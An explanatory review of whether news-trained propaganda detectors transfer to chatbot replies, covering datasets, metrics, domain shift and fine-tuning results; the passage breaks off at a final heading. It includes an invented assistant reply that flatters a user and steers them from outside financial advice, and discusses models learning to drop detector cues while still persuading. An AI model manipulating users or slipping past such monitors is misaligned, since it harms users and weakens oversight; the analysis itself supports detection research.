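# Using News Propaganda Detectors on Chatbot Replies: Which Assumptions Fail

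## What propaganda detectors learn from news, and what changes with chatbot replies

A propaganda detector is a program that estimates whether a text is propaganda, or which propaganda techniques it contains. Researchers have built such programs since at least 2017, mostly from news articles, and some journalists now use them. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for 23 techniques in any web page a fact-checker submits. The detector is part of a browser extension with more than 140,000 users.

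A chatbot, or assistant, is a language model that answers a user's messages. Users ask chatbots about money, health and politics, so a company or regulator may want to check the replies for manipulation, and might well use an existing propaganda detector to do it. Whether that works depends on how much of what the detector learned from news also holds for chatbot replies.

A detector needs to catch different things in news and in chatbot replies. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, recognise propaganda by its persuasive function, its sizable audience, the agenda of a specific group behind it, and its use of faulty reasoning or emotional appeals. A chatbot's reply usually has an audience of one, so on a strict reading it is hardly ever propaganda. The worry with chatbots is manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits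 a person's reasoning. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Persuasion*, describe persuasion, by contrast, as influence through dialogue and reasoning that respects people's freedom to choose. A doctor who tells a smoker the true odds of lung cancer puts pressure on the smoker, but this is persuasion because it works through a reason the smoker can check. A salesman who invents a deadline so that the buyer has no time to think is manipulating.

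### How a news-trained detector is made

Researchers first collect articles. People then label them, either by marking the exact words where a propaganda technique appears or by giving every article the label of the outlet that published it. Finally, the researchers train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, by adjusting it until its output matches the human labels as closely as possible. If the training goes well, the classifier also gives sensible labels to articles it was not trained on.

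The best-known collection of news articles with propaganda marked in the text is the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, which Da San Martino and colleagues published in 2019. Of its 451 articles, 372 come from 13 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run site that rates news sources, lists as propagandistic. The other 79 come from outlets without that label. Professional annotators marked every passage that used one of 18 techniques. The researchers had first tried crowdworkers, but the average one could not set personal views aside and rarely saw propaganda in a text they agreed with.

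Six of the most common techniques, with examples from the paper, look like this:

| Technique | What the annotators marked | Example | Times marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Words with strong emotional implications | "a lone lawmaker's childish shouting" | 2,547 |
| Name calling or labelling | A label the audience fears, hates or loves | "Republican congressweasels" | 1,294 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | Making something seem larger or smaller than it is | "I was not fighting with her; we were just playing." | 571 |
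| Doubt | Questioning someone's credibility | "Is he ready to be the Mayor?" | 562 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Building support through anxiety about an alternative | "stop those refugees; they are terrorists." | 367 |
| Flag-waving | Playing on national or group feeling | "entering this war will make us have a better future in our country." | 330 |

Loaded language and name calling make up just over half of the 7,485 marked instances, while straw man (refuting a distorted version of an opponent's claim) has 15 and bandwagon (arguing that everyone else is doing it) has 17. The average marked passage is 47 characters long, less than half a sentence. A classifier trained on this corpus therefore learns mostly from short passages of charged wording and has very few examples of the subtler techniques.

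Da San Martino and colleagues also limited their list to techniques that occur in journalism and that a reader can judge from the text alone. They excluded card stacking, the selective use of facts, because an annotator would have to look elsewhere to find out what the writer had left out.

The task is hard, and even with these limits, trained people often disagreed. When two pairs of annotators marked passages independently, their agreement was only 0.30 and 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Mostly, one annotator had missed a passage that the other had caught. Each pair then settled the final marks with a third person, and they kept 53% of the passages that only one annotator had noticed. A detector therefore learns to reproduce negotiated labels, so its score can look more precise than it is.

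The list of techniques has since changed. Much of the later work was part of SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams test programs on shared data. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) used 536 articles and cut the list to 14 classes. *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023) extended the original 18 techniques to 23 and sorted them into six groups: attack on reputation, justification, simplification, distraction, call, and manipulative wording. The additions include appeal to values, appeal to time (the moment has come to act) and questioning the reputation. The paper also split whataboutism, making accusing an opponent of hypocrisy a separate technique. Its dataset has 1,612 articles in six languages and more than 37,000 marked passages. The English part is the 2019 corpus with revised labels.

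SemEval-2023 adopted the 23-technique taxonomy and added three languages. Loaded language was again the largest class, at 22% of training instances according to *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (2024). *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy* extends the list to 25 by adding false equivalence and appeal to pity, and *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) uses this version.

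Labelling by outlet takes far less work, because nobody has to read the articles. Barrón-Cedeño, Jaradat and colleagues (2019) built the QProp corpus this way in *Proppy*. It contains 51,294 articles from 104 outlets. They labelled all 5,737 articles from ten of the outlets as propaganda because Media Bias/Fact Check listed those outlets as propagandistic. This method can mislabel articles, since propagandistic outlets also print ordinary news and respectable ones sometimes print propaganda.

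Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) used both kinds of label to build the detector in *When Agents Persuade*, combining the Propaganda Techniques Corpus with QProp. Because they distrusted the outlet labels, they had three experts read 500 randomly chosen QProp articles and kept the 481 on which at least two agreed. The experts judged 135 of these (28%) to be propaganda, compared with 11% of QProp by outlet label. If the 500 were a simple random sample, the experts must have judged many articles from supposedly trustworthy outlets to be propaganda. Jose and colleagues then used the cleaned set to train RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on general English text, to classify whole articles. They trained six more classifiers to detect one technique each, sentence by sentence.

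### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a detector catches 80% of the texts that contain propaganda and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. The table applies this invented detector to two invented batches of 10,000 texts. Propaganda appears in 24% of the news texts and 1% of the chatbot replies.

| Batch | Positive, flagged | Positive, missed | Clean, flagged | Clean, passed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
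|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 1,920 | 480 | 380 | 7,220 | 83% | 80% | 82% |
| Chatbot | 80 | 20 | 495 | 9,405 | 14% | 80% | 24% |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly positive, which is 1,920 out of 2,300 in the news batch. Recall is the share of positive texts that the detector flags, which is 1,920 out of 2,400. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, or twice their product divided by their sum. It stays low if either one is low, so a detector cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. When Da San Martino and colleagues labeled every sentence propaganda, recall was 100%, precision was 24% and F1 was 39%, compared with an F1 of 61% for their best detector.

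Many detectors give each text a score and flag those above a threshold the user chooses. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. It does not depend on how common positives are. The invented detector could therefore have the same excellent AUROC in both rows of the table, even though six out of seven of its alarms on chatbot replies were false.

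An F1 score is also hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted. The 2019 detector's F1 dropped from 61% to 23% when it had to both find the right passage and name the technique. Jose and colleagues report an F1 of 98% for whole articles and an average of 82% across their six techniques. That average had been 30% before they switched from marking phrases to judging sentences in the same articles.

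Average scores can also hide differences between techniques. The 23-technique classifier that Milner and colleagues use has an F1 of 42% when every instance counts equally and 24% when every technique does, as expected from a classifier that handles common techniques but fails on rare ones. The Propaganda Techniques Corpus also remains difficult. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026) reports an average F1 of about 0.24 for a modern language model trained directly on the corpus, under a somewhat different rule for partial matches.

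### Domain shift

All these scores come from tests on news. Domain shift, a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on, can seriously hurt performance. Meguellati and colleagues found that a news-trained model reached only 59% accuracy on political advertisements. If *x* is a text and *y* is its correct label, a classifier learns to estimate P(*y*|*x*), the probability of each label given the text. Four things can change between news and chat.

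**The distribution of inputs, P(*x*), changes.** Numbered steps for freezing lentil soup are not propaganda in a newspaper or a chatbot reply, so the correct label stays the same. But a classifier trained on articles about elections and migration has had almost no similar text to learn from, so its score for such a reply is an extrapolation. The Proppy detector, for example, can use counts of hedges such as "perhaps" and second-person words such as "you" as features, and a chatbot may use more of both in a short answer than a reporter does in a page.

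**The base rate, P(*y*).** About 24% of the test sentences in the 2019 corpus contain a technique. This share is high by design, since most of the articles came from propagandistic outlets. The guidelines for the 23-technique dataset, *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023), say that the team also chose sources to get mostly polarised articles rich in techniques. Chatbot logs full of recipes and spreadsheet formulas would presumably contain far fewer positives, and the second row of the table shows how that affects precision.

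The mix of labels can also change, even between one country's news and another's. In the Indian articles that Afroz and colleagues annotated, loaded language accounts for 9% of the marked passages, compared with 34% in the 2019 corpus, and smears are the most common label, at 22%. Some of the difference in loaded language arises because the two datasets use different lists of labels.

**The meaning of the label, P(*y*|*x*).** The same words can deserve a different label in a chatbot reply than in a news article. In an opinion piece, "There is no alternative. You must act now" would count as a false dilemma, the technique of denying that other choices exist. For a chatbot user whose throat is swelling after a bee sting, it is good advice. The label's meaning also changes if the person running the detector uses it to answer a different question. Annotators judged whether a passage uses a technique,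 whereas someone checking a chatbot wants to know whether the reply manipulates.

**The label set.** The news taxonomies have no technique for dependence cues, wording that encourages the user to rely on the assistant or consult others less. For example, a chatbot might tell a lonely user, "You can always bring this to me instead of your sister." The 2019 detector labels each word with one of 18 techniques or "none", so it can only label the words in this cue with a wrong technique or "none".

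These differences require different fixes. If only the base rate has changed, an operator (the business that deploys the chatbot) can raise the threshold and accept that the detector will miss more propaganda. If the inputs are unfamiliar, the detector needs training on text that looks like chat. If the meaning of a label or the list of labels is wrong, people have to label replies from scratch.

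### Five assumptions behind using a news detector on chatbot replies

Two invented examples make the gap easier to see. The first is a sentence from an imaginary partisan news site:

> "The traitors in the ministry are selling our children's future to foreign vultures, and only a coward would stay silent."

The second is a reply from an imaginary assistant inside a savings app. The user has asked whether to see an independent adviser before moving money into the app's own fund:

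> "That's a thoughtful question, and it's entirely your decision. Many people in your position find that outside advice can add some confusion at this stage. Since we've already worked through your goals together, it might be simplest to make the transfer tonight and revisit it later."

If the fund charges high fees and the assistant has instructions to keep users away from outside advisers, the reply is manipulative, and arguably worse for its reader than the news sentence is for most of its audience. Expecting a news-trained detector to catch both the reply and the news sentence relies on five assumptions.

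1. *Manipulation shows in charged wording.* The news sentence has "traitors", "vultures" and "coward", which is exactly the material that fills the training data. The strongest word in the savings reply may be "confusion", and "some" softens even that. The 2019 detector makes matters harder for such a reply, because it first judges the whole sentence and then turns down the technique scores inside any sentence that looks clean.

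2. *A technique's presence signals manipulation.* An annotator could fairly mark "many people in your position" as an appeal to popularity. Yet the identical phrase might introduce a true and useful statistic. The guidelines for the 23 techniques define them broadly, as tools for influencing opinions or motivating people to act, and honest advisers do both all day. In a corpus where more than four articles in five come from propagandistic outlets, treating a technique as a bad sign costs little. With helpful answers it could cost a great deal.

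3. *The taxonomy covers the tactics.* Most of the work in the savings reply is done by a compliment, a claim of shared history and a nudge away from other people's advice. None of the 25 techniques in the longest version of the list is flattery of the reader, and none is encouraging the reader to depend on the writer. The researchers were listing what partisan journalists do, and a newspaper has little chance to tell one reader that the two of them have worked through the reader's goals together.

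4. *The text can be judged without its reader.* Da San Martino and colleagues built this assumption into their list when they left out card stacking. It is reasonable for an article that thousands of people read in the same form. Whether the savings reply is manipulative depends on the fees, on the hidden instructions, and on the user. Someone who has already seen three advisers and keeps putting off the decision might be well served by a gentle push.

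5. *The source predicts the label.* QProp rests on this, and Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues worried that a detector would learn to recognise outlets instead of propaganda. They split the corpus so that no outlet appeared in both the training and the test articles. A detector that relied on words and short phrases scored an average F1 of 3% when it had seen one propagandistic outlet in training, and 45% when it had seen five. One that used three-letter sequences, which capture style more than topic, reached 64% with five. When the same outlets had appeared on both sides, the two scored 76% and 82%, though the training sets differed in size and the comparison is therefore rough. With a chatbot the shortcut disappears altogether. The model that wrote the savings reply also explains how to freeze soup, and a label that is the same for every text it writes gives a classifier nothing to learn from.

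## What happened when news-trained detectors were used outside the news

Researchers tried news-trained propaganda detectors on other human writing years before they tried them on text from language models, and the detectors lost most of their skill outside the news. In *Cross-Domain Learning for Classifying Propaganda in Online Contents*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on five collections from three genres and tested each classifier on the other collections. Half of each collection counts as propaganda.

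| Collection | Texts | Counted as propaganda | Counted as ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 7,798 | Articles from blacklisted outlets | Articles from trusted outlets |
| News sentences | 7,876 | Sentences that annotators marked | Sentences they left unmarked |
| Whole speeches | 288 | Joseph Goebbels, Donald Trump | Winston Churchill, Barack Obama |
| Speech sentences | 24,934 | The same two speakers | The same two speakers |
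| Tweets | 17,926 | Accounts of Russia's Internet Research Agency, 2016 | Random tweets from June 2009 |

The labels for text outside the news are crude. Wang, Shen and colleagues accept that all four politicians gave some propagandistic speeches, and assume only that Goebbels and Trump gave more of them. The two sets of tweets differ in year as well as author, so a classifier could do well just by relying on topics such as the 2016 election, which are absent from the June 2009 tweets. Some apparent failures in a new genre may be disagreement between the labels.

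### From news to tweets and speeches

One of the classifiers was logistic regression, which gives each word or phrase a weight and adds them up. After training on news articles, it had an F1 of 0.930 on other news articles but did much worse elsewhere. The accuracy column can be calculated from the precision and recall because half the texts are positive.

| Tested on | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
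|---|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | 0.564 | 0.685 | 0.619 | 58% |
| Whole speeches | 0.510 | 0.889 | 0.648 | 52% |
| Speech sentences | 0.481 | 0.556 | 0.516 | 48% |
| Tweets | 0.571 | 0.454 | 0.506 | 56% |

On speech sentences, the detector did slightly worse than a coin flip, although its F1 of 0.516 might suggest it was mediocre but still of some use. Its F1 on tweets was even lower, yet it was right more often there.

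A detector can get a high F1 score by flagging many texts. On balanced data, a program that labels every text propaganda has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.667. That is higher than any score in the table. This baseline depends on the proportion of propaganda in the data, which is why the same method scored only 39% on the 2019 corpus.

A model trained on news sentences got a misleading F1 of 0.670 on whole speeches, only slightly above the always-positive program. Its recall was 1.000 and its precision was 0.503. With 144 speeches on each side, it therefore flagged all 144 speeches by Goebbels and Trump and 142 of the 144 by Churchill and Obama, so it barely distinguished the two groups.

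The same caution applies to the remedy Wang, Shen and colleagues proposed. They suspected that strict yes-or-no labels made a model fit its training genre too closely, so they trained a neural network on pairs of texts, only to score the more propagandistic text in each pair higher. For a network trained on news articles and tested on tweets, this raised F1 from 0.287 to 0.649, because the new network flagged about four times as many tweets. Precision stayed at 0.532, and accuracy rose from roughly 51% to 55%.

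To see what the classifiers had learned from news, Wang, Shen and colleagues trained logistic regression on the news sentences with names removed and listed the words that most strongly predicted propaganda. These words included "absolutely", "shocking", "devastating", "ridiculous", "impossible", "lies" and "hell", along with topical words such as "administration" and "american". They also used a standard dictionary that sorts words into psychological categories. The categories most indicative of propaganda were emotion in general, negative emotion, anger, swearing and certainty.

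Some of these cues would be misleading in a chatbot reply. Assistants often begin answers to harmless requests with "Absolutely", and "devastating" may well be the right word in a reply about a house fire. A manipulative reply can also contain none of these cues, as in the savings example.

The news-article classifier also relied partly on names. When the researchers removed proper nouns, its score fell only from 0.930 to 0.915 on news articles, but from 0.506 to 0.427 on tweets. So part of its performance on tweets came from recognizing the people and topics propagandists wrote about, which doesn't help with a conversation about an unrelated topic such as pensions. Mixing genres in training didn't help either. A logistic regression trained on speeches, tweets and news articles together scored 0.542 on news sentences, against 0.619 for one trained on news articles alone.

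Newer language models still do worse outside the news. *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Cross-domain Propaganda Detection* (Ahmed, 2025), a master's project, repeated the experiment with BERT and XLNet, two pretrained models of the same general kind as RoBERTa. After training on news articles, XLNet was right 97% of the time on other news articles, 67% on tweets, 59% on speeches and 53% on speech sentences. The corresponding figures for BERT were 88%, 70%, 59% and 56%. These figures may be unreliable, because another result in the project pairs an accuracy of 93% with an F1 of 98%, which is arithmetically impossible. But the size of the drop agrees with the earlier work.

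Naming the technique is harder still, and detectors do best on the common techniques. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* applies the news taxonomy to parliamentary debates and social media. Its F1 for loaded language ranges from 0.32 to 0.68 across three languages, while its F1 for guilt by association is zero in all three. *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* dropped the seven techniques that were rarest in the news data before applying a news-trained classifier to other material. That was sensible, but it meant the classifier could not identify those techniques in the new material.

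### Articles that models wrote on request

Propaganda written by language models is already circulating. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines French news-style articles attributed to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation, and reports direct evidence that the operation used a language model to produce them. A detector that caught such articles would be useful even if it did not work on chatbot replies.

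Jose and colleagues tested whether their news-trained detector worked outside the news. They trained its whole-article classifier on 485 propaganda articles and 359 others. The Propaganda Techniques Corpus supplied 350 of the propaganda articles but only 13 of the others, and the hand-checked part of QProp supplied the remaining 135 and 346. A program that could only tell which collection an article came from would therefore have been right about 82% of the time. The detector's F1 of 0.98 on held-out articles may partly reflect this shortcut, so its results on new text are a better measure of its quality.

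To get new text, the researchers took 1,000 QProp articles and had a small OpenAI model reduce each to a thesis, such as a claim about Brexit talks or oil production. They then asked three models to turn theses into news articles. One prompt demanded propaganda: an extreme viewpoint, selective facts, a "passionate and urgent tone" and an attempt to manipulate the reader. The other demanded a neutral article with no loaded language, all viewpoints and attributed claims. This is the share that the detector flagged:

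| Model | Requested propaganda | Requested neutral articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 14.4% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99% | 24.5% |

GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the same prompt. When GPT-4o had a standing instruction not to produce propaganda, the detector still flagged 99% of its articles.

These percentages depend on both how well the models followed the prompt and how accurately the detector classified the articles. To separate the two, three people (two of the researchers and a lab colleague) labelled 200 of the Llama articles without seeing the detector's results. One read all 200 and the others read 100 each. The detector agreed with each reader on 93% to 99% of the articles. The person who read all 200 disagreed with it on 13, all of which the detector had flagged and the reader considered clean. Between them, the other two considered three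 flagged articles clean and found two articles that the detector had missed.

That is strong agreement, and most of the detector's errors were false positives. The agreement also suggests that the unflagged 23% of Llama's requested propaganda was milder than the prompt asked for. The neutral articles are harder to interpret because more than half of the theses came from articles that the detector itself had classed as propaganda. A neutral account of a slanted thesis can remain slanted, so not every flag in the last column is a mistake. Nobody checked the GPT-4o and Mistral articles by hand, so Mistral's 24.5%, the most worrying number in the table for anyone who wants to screen ordinary text, comes from the detector alone.

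The test was also easy in that the prompts asked for a clear contrast between propaganda and neutral articles. The technique classifiers found an average of 24 technique instances per article in Llama's requested propaganda, and two or three in its neutral articles. All three models also used more loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving than the human propagandists in QProp, and GPT-4o used about four times as many appeals to fear. Name-calling was the exception, since Llama used it about a third as often as humans did. Overall, the models exaggerated the features that the detector had learned from newspapers. A five-sentence chatbot reply contains far fewer instances for a detector to find.

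### Where the technique classifiers went wrong

The six sentence-level classifiers agreed less with the human annotators than the whole-article detector did. The table gives each classifier's F1 on news sentences and its agreement with the three annotators on the Llama articles, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The last column summarises Jose and colleagues' manual error analysis.

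| Technique | F1 on news | Agreement with people | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.80 | 0.70–0.75 | Flags vivid but harmless wording, such as sugar prices "languishing at multi-year lows" |
| Name-calling | 0.84 | 0.45–0.52 | Flags insults that a reporter is only quoting |
| Appeal to fear | 0.79 | 0.45–0.52 | Confuses factual reports about danger with scaremongering |
| Flag-waving | 0.92 | 0.40–0.49 | Flags "our community" and "our state" whatever the context |
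| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.78 | 0.27–0.60 | Cannot tell a true superlative from an inflated one |
| Doubt | 0.76 | 0.03–0.37 | Mainly flags questions |

The flag-waving classifier had the best score on news but only moderate agreement with people on model-written articles. It wrongly flagged a sentence from someone who was "praying for our state following the earthquake". In partisan news, "our state" probably tends to come with an appeal to group loyalty, so a classifier can score well by learning the phrase without learning to recognize the appeal. The researchers dropped another technique, doubt, from their later analysis because agreement on it was so low.

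These errors are unsurprising for a system that reads one sentence at a time. Judging whether "the most gerrymandered map in the country" is an exaggeration requires knowing about the other maps, and judging whether an insult is name-calling requires knowing who is speaking. The researchers had tried to limit false alarms by flagging a sentence only when the classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.90, but the errors still occurred. A stricter threshold removes doubtful cases, but a classifier that has learned the wrong cue can still give a wrong label a high probability.

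Chatbots also ask questions, such as "Did the doctor check your blood pressure?", and write about danger, as when they explain the signs of a stroke. It is unknown how often such sentences would set off these classifiers, because Jose and colleagues ran them only on news articles and model-written articles.

The whole-article detector flagged some neutral Llama articles. These contained 2.6 technique instances on average, compared with 2.2 in the neutral Llama articles that it passed. The researchers suggest that a few extra cues can be enough to get a borderline article flagged. That may be true, but a difference of less than half an instance does not explain much, and the corresponding difference for Mistral could have been due to chance. The detector must also be responding to other features, which nobody has identified.

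### Did fine-tuning remove influence or only its cues?

Jose and colleagues then used their data to make Llama 3.1 less likely to write propaganda. They built pairs of articles on the same thesis, one propagandistic and one neutral, and fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on them using three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate only the neutral articles. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer the neutral article in each pair. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) does both in one step. They then asked each version to write propaganda on 250 new theses.

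| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles flagged as propaganda | Technique instances per article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 24.1 |
| After DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 5.7 |
| After ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

The training pairs taught the model to avoid a style, and the detector recognises propaganda largely by style, so a model could pass the detector by making the same one-sided case in calmer language. The counts of technique instances and flagged articles can apparently diverge, since among the first two fine-tuned versions, supervised fine-tuning left slightly more technique instances than DPO but half as many flagged articles.

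The researchers addressed this worry with a blinded check. Two of the annotators read 50 articles from the ORPO version. One judged that 49 were not propaganda, and the other judged that none were. The result is more convincing because these two had been readier to see propaganda in the earlier check. It rules out the simplest form of the worry, that the model had found a quirk of the detector and was still writing articles that anyone would recognise as propaganda.

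This does not settle the question of influence. If someone asked the fine-tuned model to argue that a city should sell its water company, it could describe, in calm language, three cities where bills fell after a sale and leave out four where they rose. A reader who had only the text could not detect the omission. For that reason, the 2019 corpus leaves out selective use of facts, and the annotators had trained on its definitions.

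Measuring what readers believe after reading the articles would directly test how persuasive they are. Jose and colleagues cite such an experiment on an older model, in which 43.5% of people who read GPT-3's propaganda agreed with its thesis, compared with 24.4% of a control group. Nobody has reported the same measurement for the fine-tuned model's articles, so the drop from 77% to 10% is good evidence that the model stopped writing recognisable propaganda, but weak evidence about how persuasive its articles still are.

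The distinction matters even more for chatbots than for articles. If an operator trained an assistant until a news-trained detector stopped flagging its replies, the training would mainly reduce the cues that the detector can pick up. It would not penalize flattery or nudges away from outside advice.

### Political answers scored with a propaganda rubric

The studies so far used classifiers trained on labelled text. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead used a zero-shot judge, a language model that labels text from written instructions alone. Their study is relevant because it applied ideas about propaganda to actual chatbot answers, and because nobody had asked the chatbots to be persuasive.

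The researchers started with 1,200 Chinese-language news stories from a platform that tracks online trolls. A model turned each story into an open question with the names, places and dates removed. A story about a factory laying off 500 workers might become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. They put every question to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and to OpenAI's o3-mini-high, in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English, and collected 7,200 answers.

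GPT-4o then scored each answer from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: agreement with official Chinese ideology, one-sided choice of information, emotional language and symbols, avoidance of criticism, and stock slogans. An answer counted as propaganda if it scored 1 or more on any dimension.

| Language of the question | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 82 of 1,200 (6.8%) | 58 of 1,200 (4.8%) |
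| Traditional Chinese | 29 (2.4%) | 19 (1.6%) |
| English | 1 (0.1%) | 2 (0.2%) |

Language made more difference than the choice of model. DeepSeek-R1 had the higher rate in both Chinese scripts, but the gap in Traditional Chinese was ten answers and could easily be chance. Answers to questions about international relations received the most labels, at 23% for DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for o3-mini-high in Simplified Chinese.

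These rates depend heavily on the rule that any nonzero score counts as propaganda. The rubric defines a score of 1 as a minor or isolated sign, such as a single official term, and an answer can get one on any of five dimensions. If the judge mistakenly gave a 1 on each dimension just 1% of the time, independently, it would label 4.9% of answers with no propaganda as propaganda. That is about the rate for o3-mini-high in Simplified Chinese. The real scores are surely not independent, and this calculation doesn't show that the labels are wrong, but it does show that a small error rate on each dimension could produce a rate of that size. Huang and colleagues report only the yes-or-no labels, not the spread of scores, so we can't tell how many answers would still count if the rule required a 2.

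In one example, o3-mini-high answers a question about foreign surveillance in Simplified Chinese with phrases such as "win-win cooperation", "core interests" and "red lines". These phrases are staples of Chinese official statements, but a model would also be likely to pick them up from ordinary Simplified Chinese writing about diplomacy, and an English-speaking diplomat might use any of them. The judge may have detected a diplomatic register more than an attempt to influence anyone.

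Other examples are harder to dismiss. Asked how regions might rebuild their economies through cultural events, DeepSeek-R1 cited only Chinese successes, without criticism, when it answered in Simplified Chinese. Its Traditional Chinese answer drew on Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and its English answer discussed failures as well as successes. When a question about education already contained some official vocabulary, DeepSeek-R1's Simplified Chinese answer added about a dozen more official terms, while o3-mini-high added two. A reader of the Simplified Chinese answers would get a narrower picture of the world and could not easily tell.

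Huang and colleagues compared the judge with one human annotator and reported 93% agreement for DeepSeek-R1 and 97% for o3-mini-high. They describe each sample as 30 flagged and 30 unflagged answers, but their precision, recall and accuracy figures fit 15 flagged and 45 unflagged. On that reading, the annotator rejected three of the 15 flags for DeepSeek-R1 and two of the 15 for o3-mini-high, and found propaganda in one of the 45 DeepSeek-R1 answers that the judge had passed. The same rate across all 3,488 DeepSeek-R1 answers that the judge passed would mean nearly 80 misses, compared with 112 flags in total. One case is far too few to estimate the miss rate, but the reported recall of 92% cannot be assumed to hold for the full set.

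The study also found anti-American sentiment in 5.0% of DeepSeek-R1's answers in Simplified Chinese and in none of o3-mini-high's answers in any language. The paper's text sets the threshold for this sentiment at a score of 1, but the printed instructions to the judge require a 2. If the judge followed its instructions, it counted mild agreement with Beijing but not mild criticism of the United States, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

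### Manipulation in dialogue and the "Fox News" dataset

A detector trained on manipulative conversation might be a better starting point than one trained on news, since the real concern with chatbots is manipulation. For *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 4,000 film dialogues between two characters and had three people label each one for manipulation. Their taxonomy has 11 techniques, including intimidation, feigned innocence and playing the victim, and five vulnerabilities that a manipulator might exploit, including dependency and low self-esteem. These categories are much closer to what can go wrong in a two-party conversation than news propaganda categories such as flag-waving.

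The researchers then asked whether existing datasets could teach a model to spot such manipulation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and Llama-2-13B on seven of them and tested the models on the film dialogues. RoBERTa fine-tuned on the "Fox News" dataset had the worst result of all, identifying none of the manipulative dialogues.

The classifier that failed on conversation was trained to detect hate speech in reader comments. *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (2017) introduced its dataset, which contains 1,528 comments from ten discussion threads on the Fox News website. Annotators marked 435 of the comments as hateful, meaning that they threatened or demeaned people because of their ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity. The dataset has no news articles or propaganda labels, so this result doesn't show that a news-trained detector fails on conversation.

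The result still holds a lesson about borrowed labels. Llama-2-13B, trained on the same comments, made the opposite mistake and flagged nearly every dialogue, manipulative or not. It had done the same before any training, so the comments had taught it next to nothing. In the version of the test where all three annotators agreed, about 69% of the dialogues are manipulative, so a program that flags everything is right 69% of the time. Here is how the real models compare:

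| Model and training data | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, reader comments labelled for hate | 0% | 0% | 31% |
| Llama-2-13B, the same comments | 69% | 99.7% | 69% |
| Llama-2-13B, posts labelled for stress | 72% | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no training examples | 79% | 68% | 66% |
| RoBERTa, film dialogues | 79% | 90% | 77% |
| Llama-2-13B, film dialogues | 83% | 84% | 77% |

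Training on the best of the borrowed datasets, posts about mental stress, gained about four percentage points over flagging everything. Training on the film dialogues themselves gained only eight. GPT-4 Turbo did worse than flagging everything on this measure, though it could distinguish many of the manipulative dialogues from the others. It labeled 312 of the 899 dialogues without manipulation as manipulative, and the researchers noticed that it tended to mistake swearing and general rudeness for manipulation. The charged-wording assumption therefore also appears in a model that nobody had trained on propaganda labels.

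*SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) argues that films follow tropes and their dialogue may not resemble everyday talk. It uses conversations from reality shows instead, though these arguably don't resemble everyday talk either. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) built a set of 5,000 dialogues from real-world sources for *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*.

*ConVAWG* (2026) describes computer-generated dialogues that depict abuse of women and girls at five levels of escalation. A detector trained only on the film dialogues in MentalManip had an AUROC of 90% on them. It flagged every dialogue at the highest level and 37% of those at the lowest. The detector ranked the dialogues well, but its threshold was badly placed. This is more hopeful than the failures in the speech and tweet tests, because an operator can move a threshold. But these dialogues are between an abuser and a victim,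 and an assistant that steers a customer towards an expensive fund is unlikely to sound like either.

### Requested propaganda and ordinary assistance

The tests on model output differ from cases where a chatbot manipulates its user in who is trying to influence whom. In the experiment by Jose and colleagues, the person typing the prompt plays the propagandist and uses the model to produce text aimed at a later reader. The detector's job is much the same as in a newsroom, which helps explain why it did so well. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) also concerns persuasive text that models generate. When a chatbot manipulates its user, the person who typed the prompt is the target and has asked for something other than persuasion.

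The answers that Huang and colleagues collected are closer to that situation, since the user wanted information and any slant came from the model. But they were single answers to abstract questions, many about public affairs. No operator was trying to sell anything, and there was no earlier conversation to exploit. The judge checked for one government's narratives, so a reply that used flattery to talk the user into a bad purchase would have scored zero on all five dimensions.

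Everyday help has a different mix of persuasion from either. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) found persuasive techniques in the vast majority of the model replies it audited. Appeals to logic were the most common, and none of the six classifiers that Jose and colleagues built is designed to detect them. Nobody appears to have published a test of a news-trained propaganda classifier on ordinary conversations like these. The closest evidence on false alarms is the detector's false-alarm rate on neutral articles, which ranged from 0% to 24.5% depending on the model that wrote them. There is no comparable figure for how much manipulation the detector would miss in helpful-sounding replies.

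## Polished and hedged style

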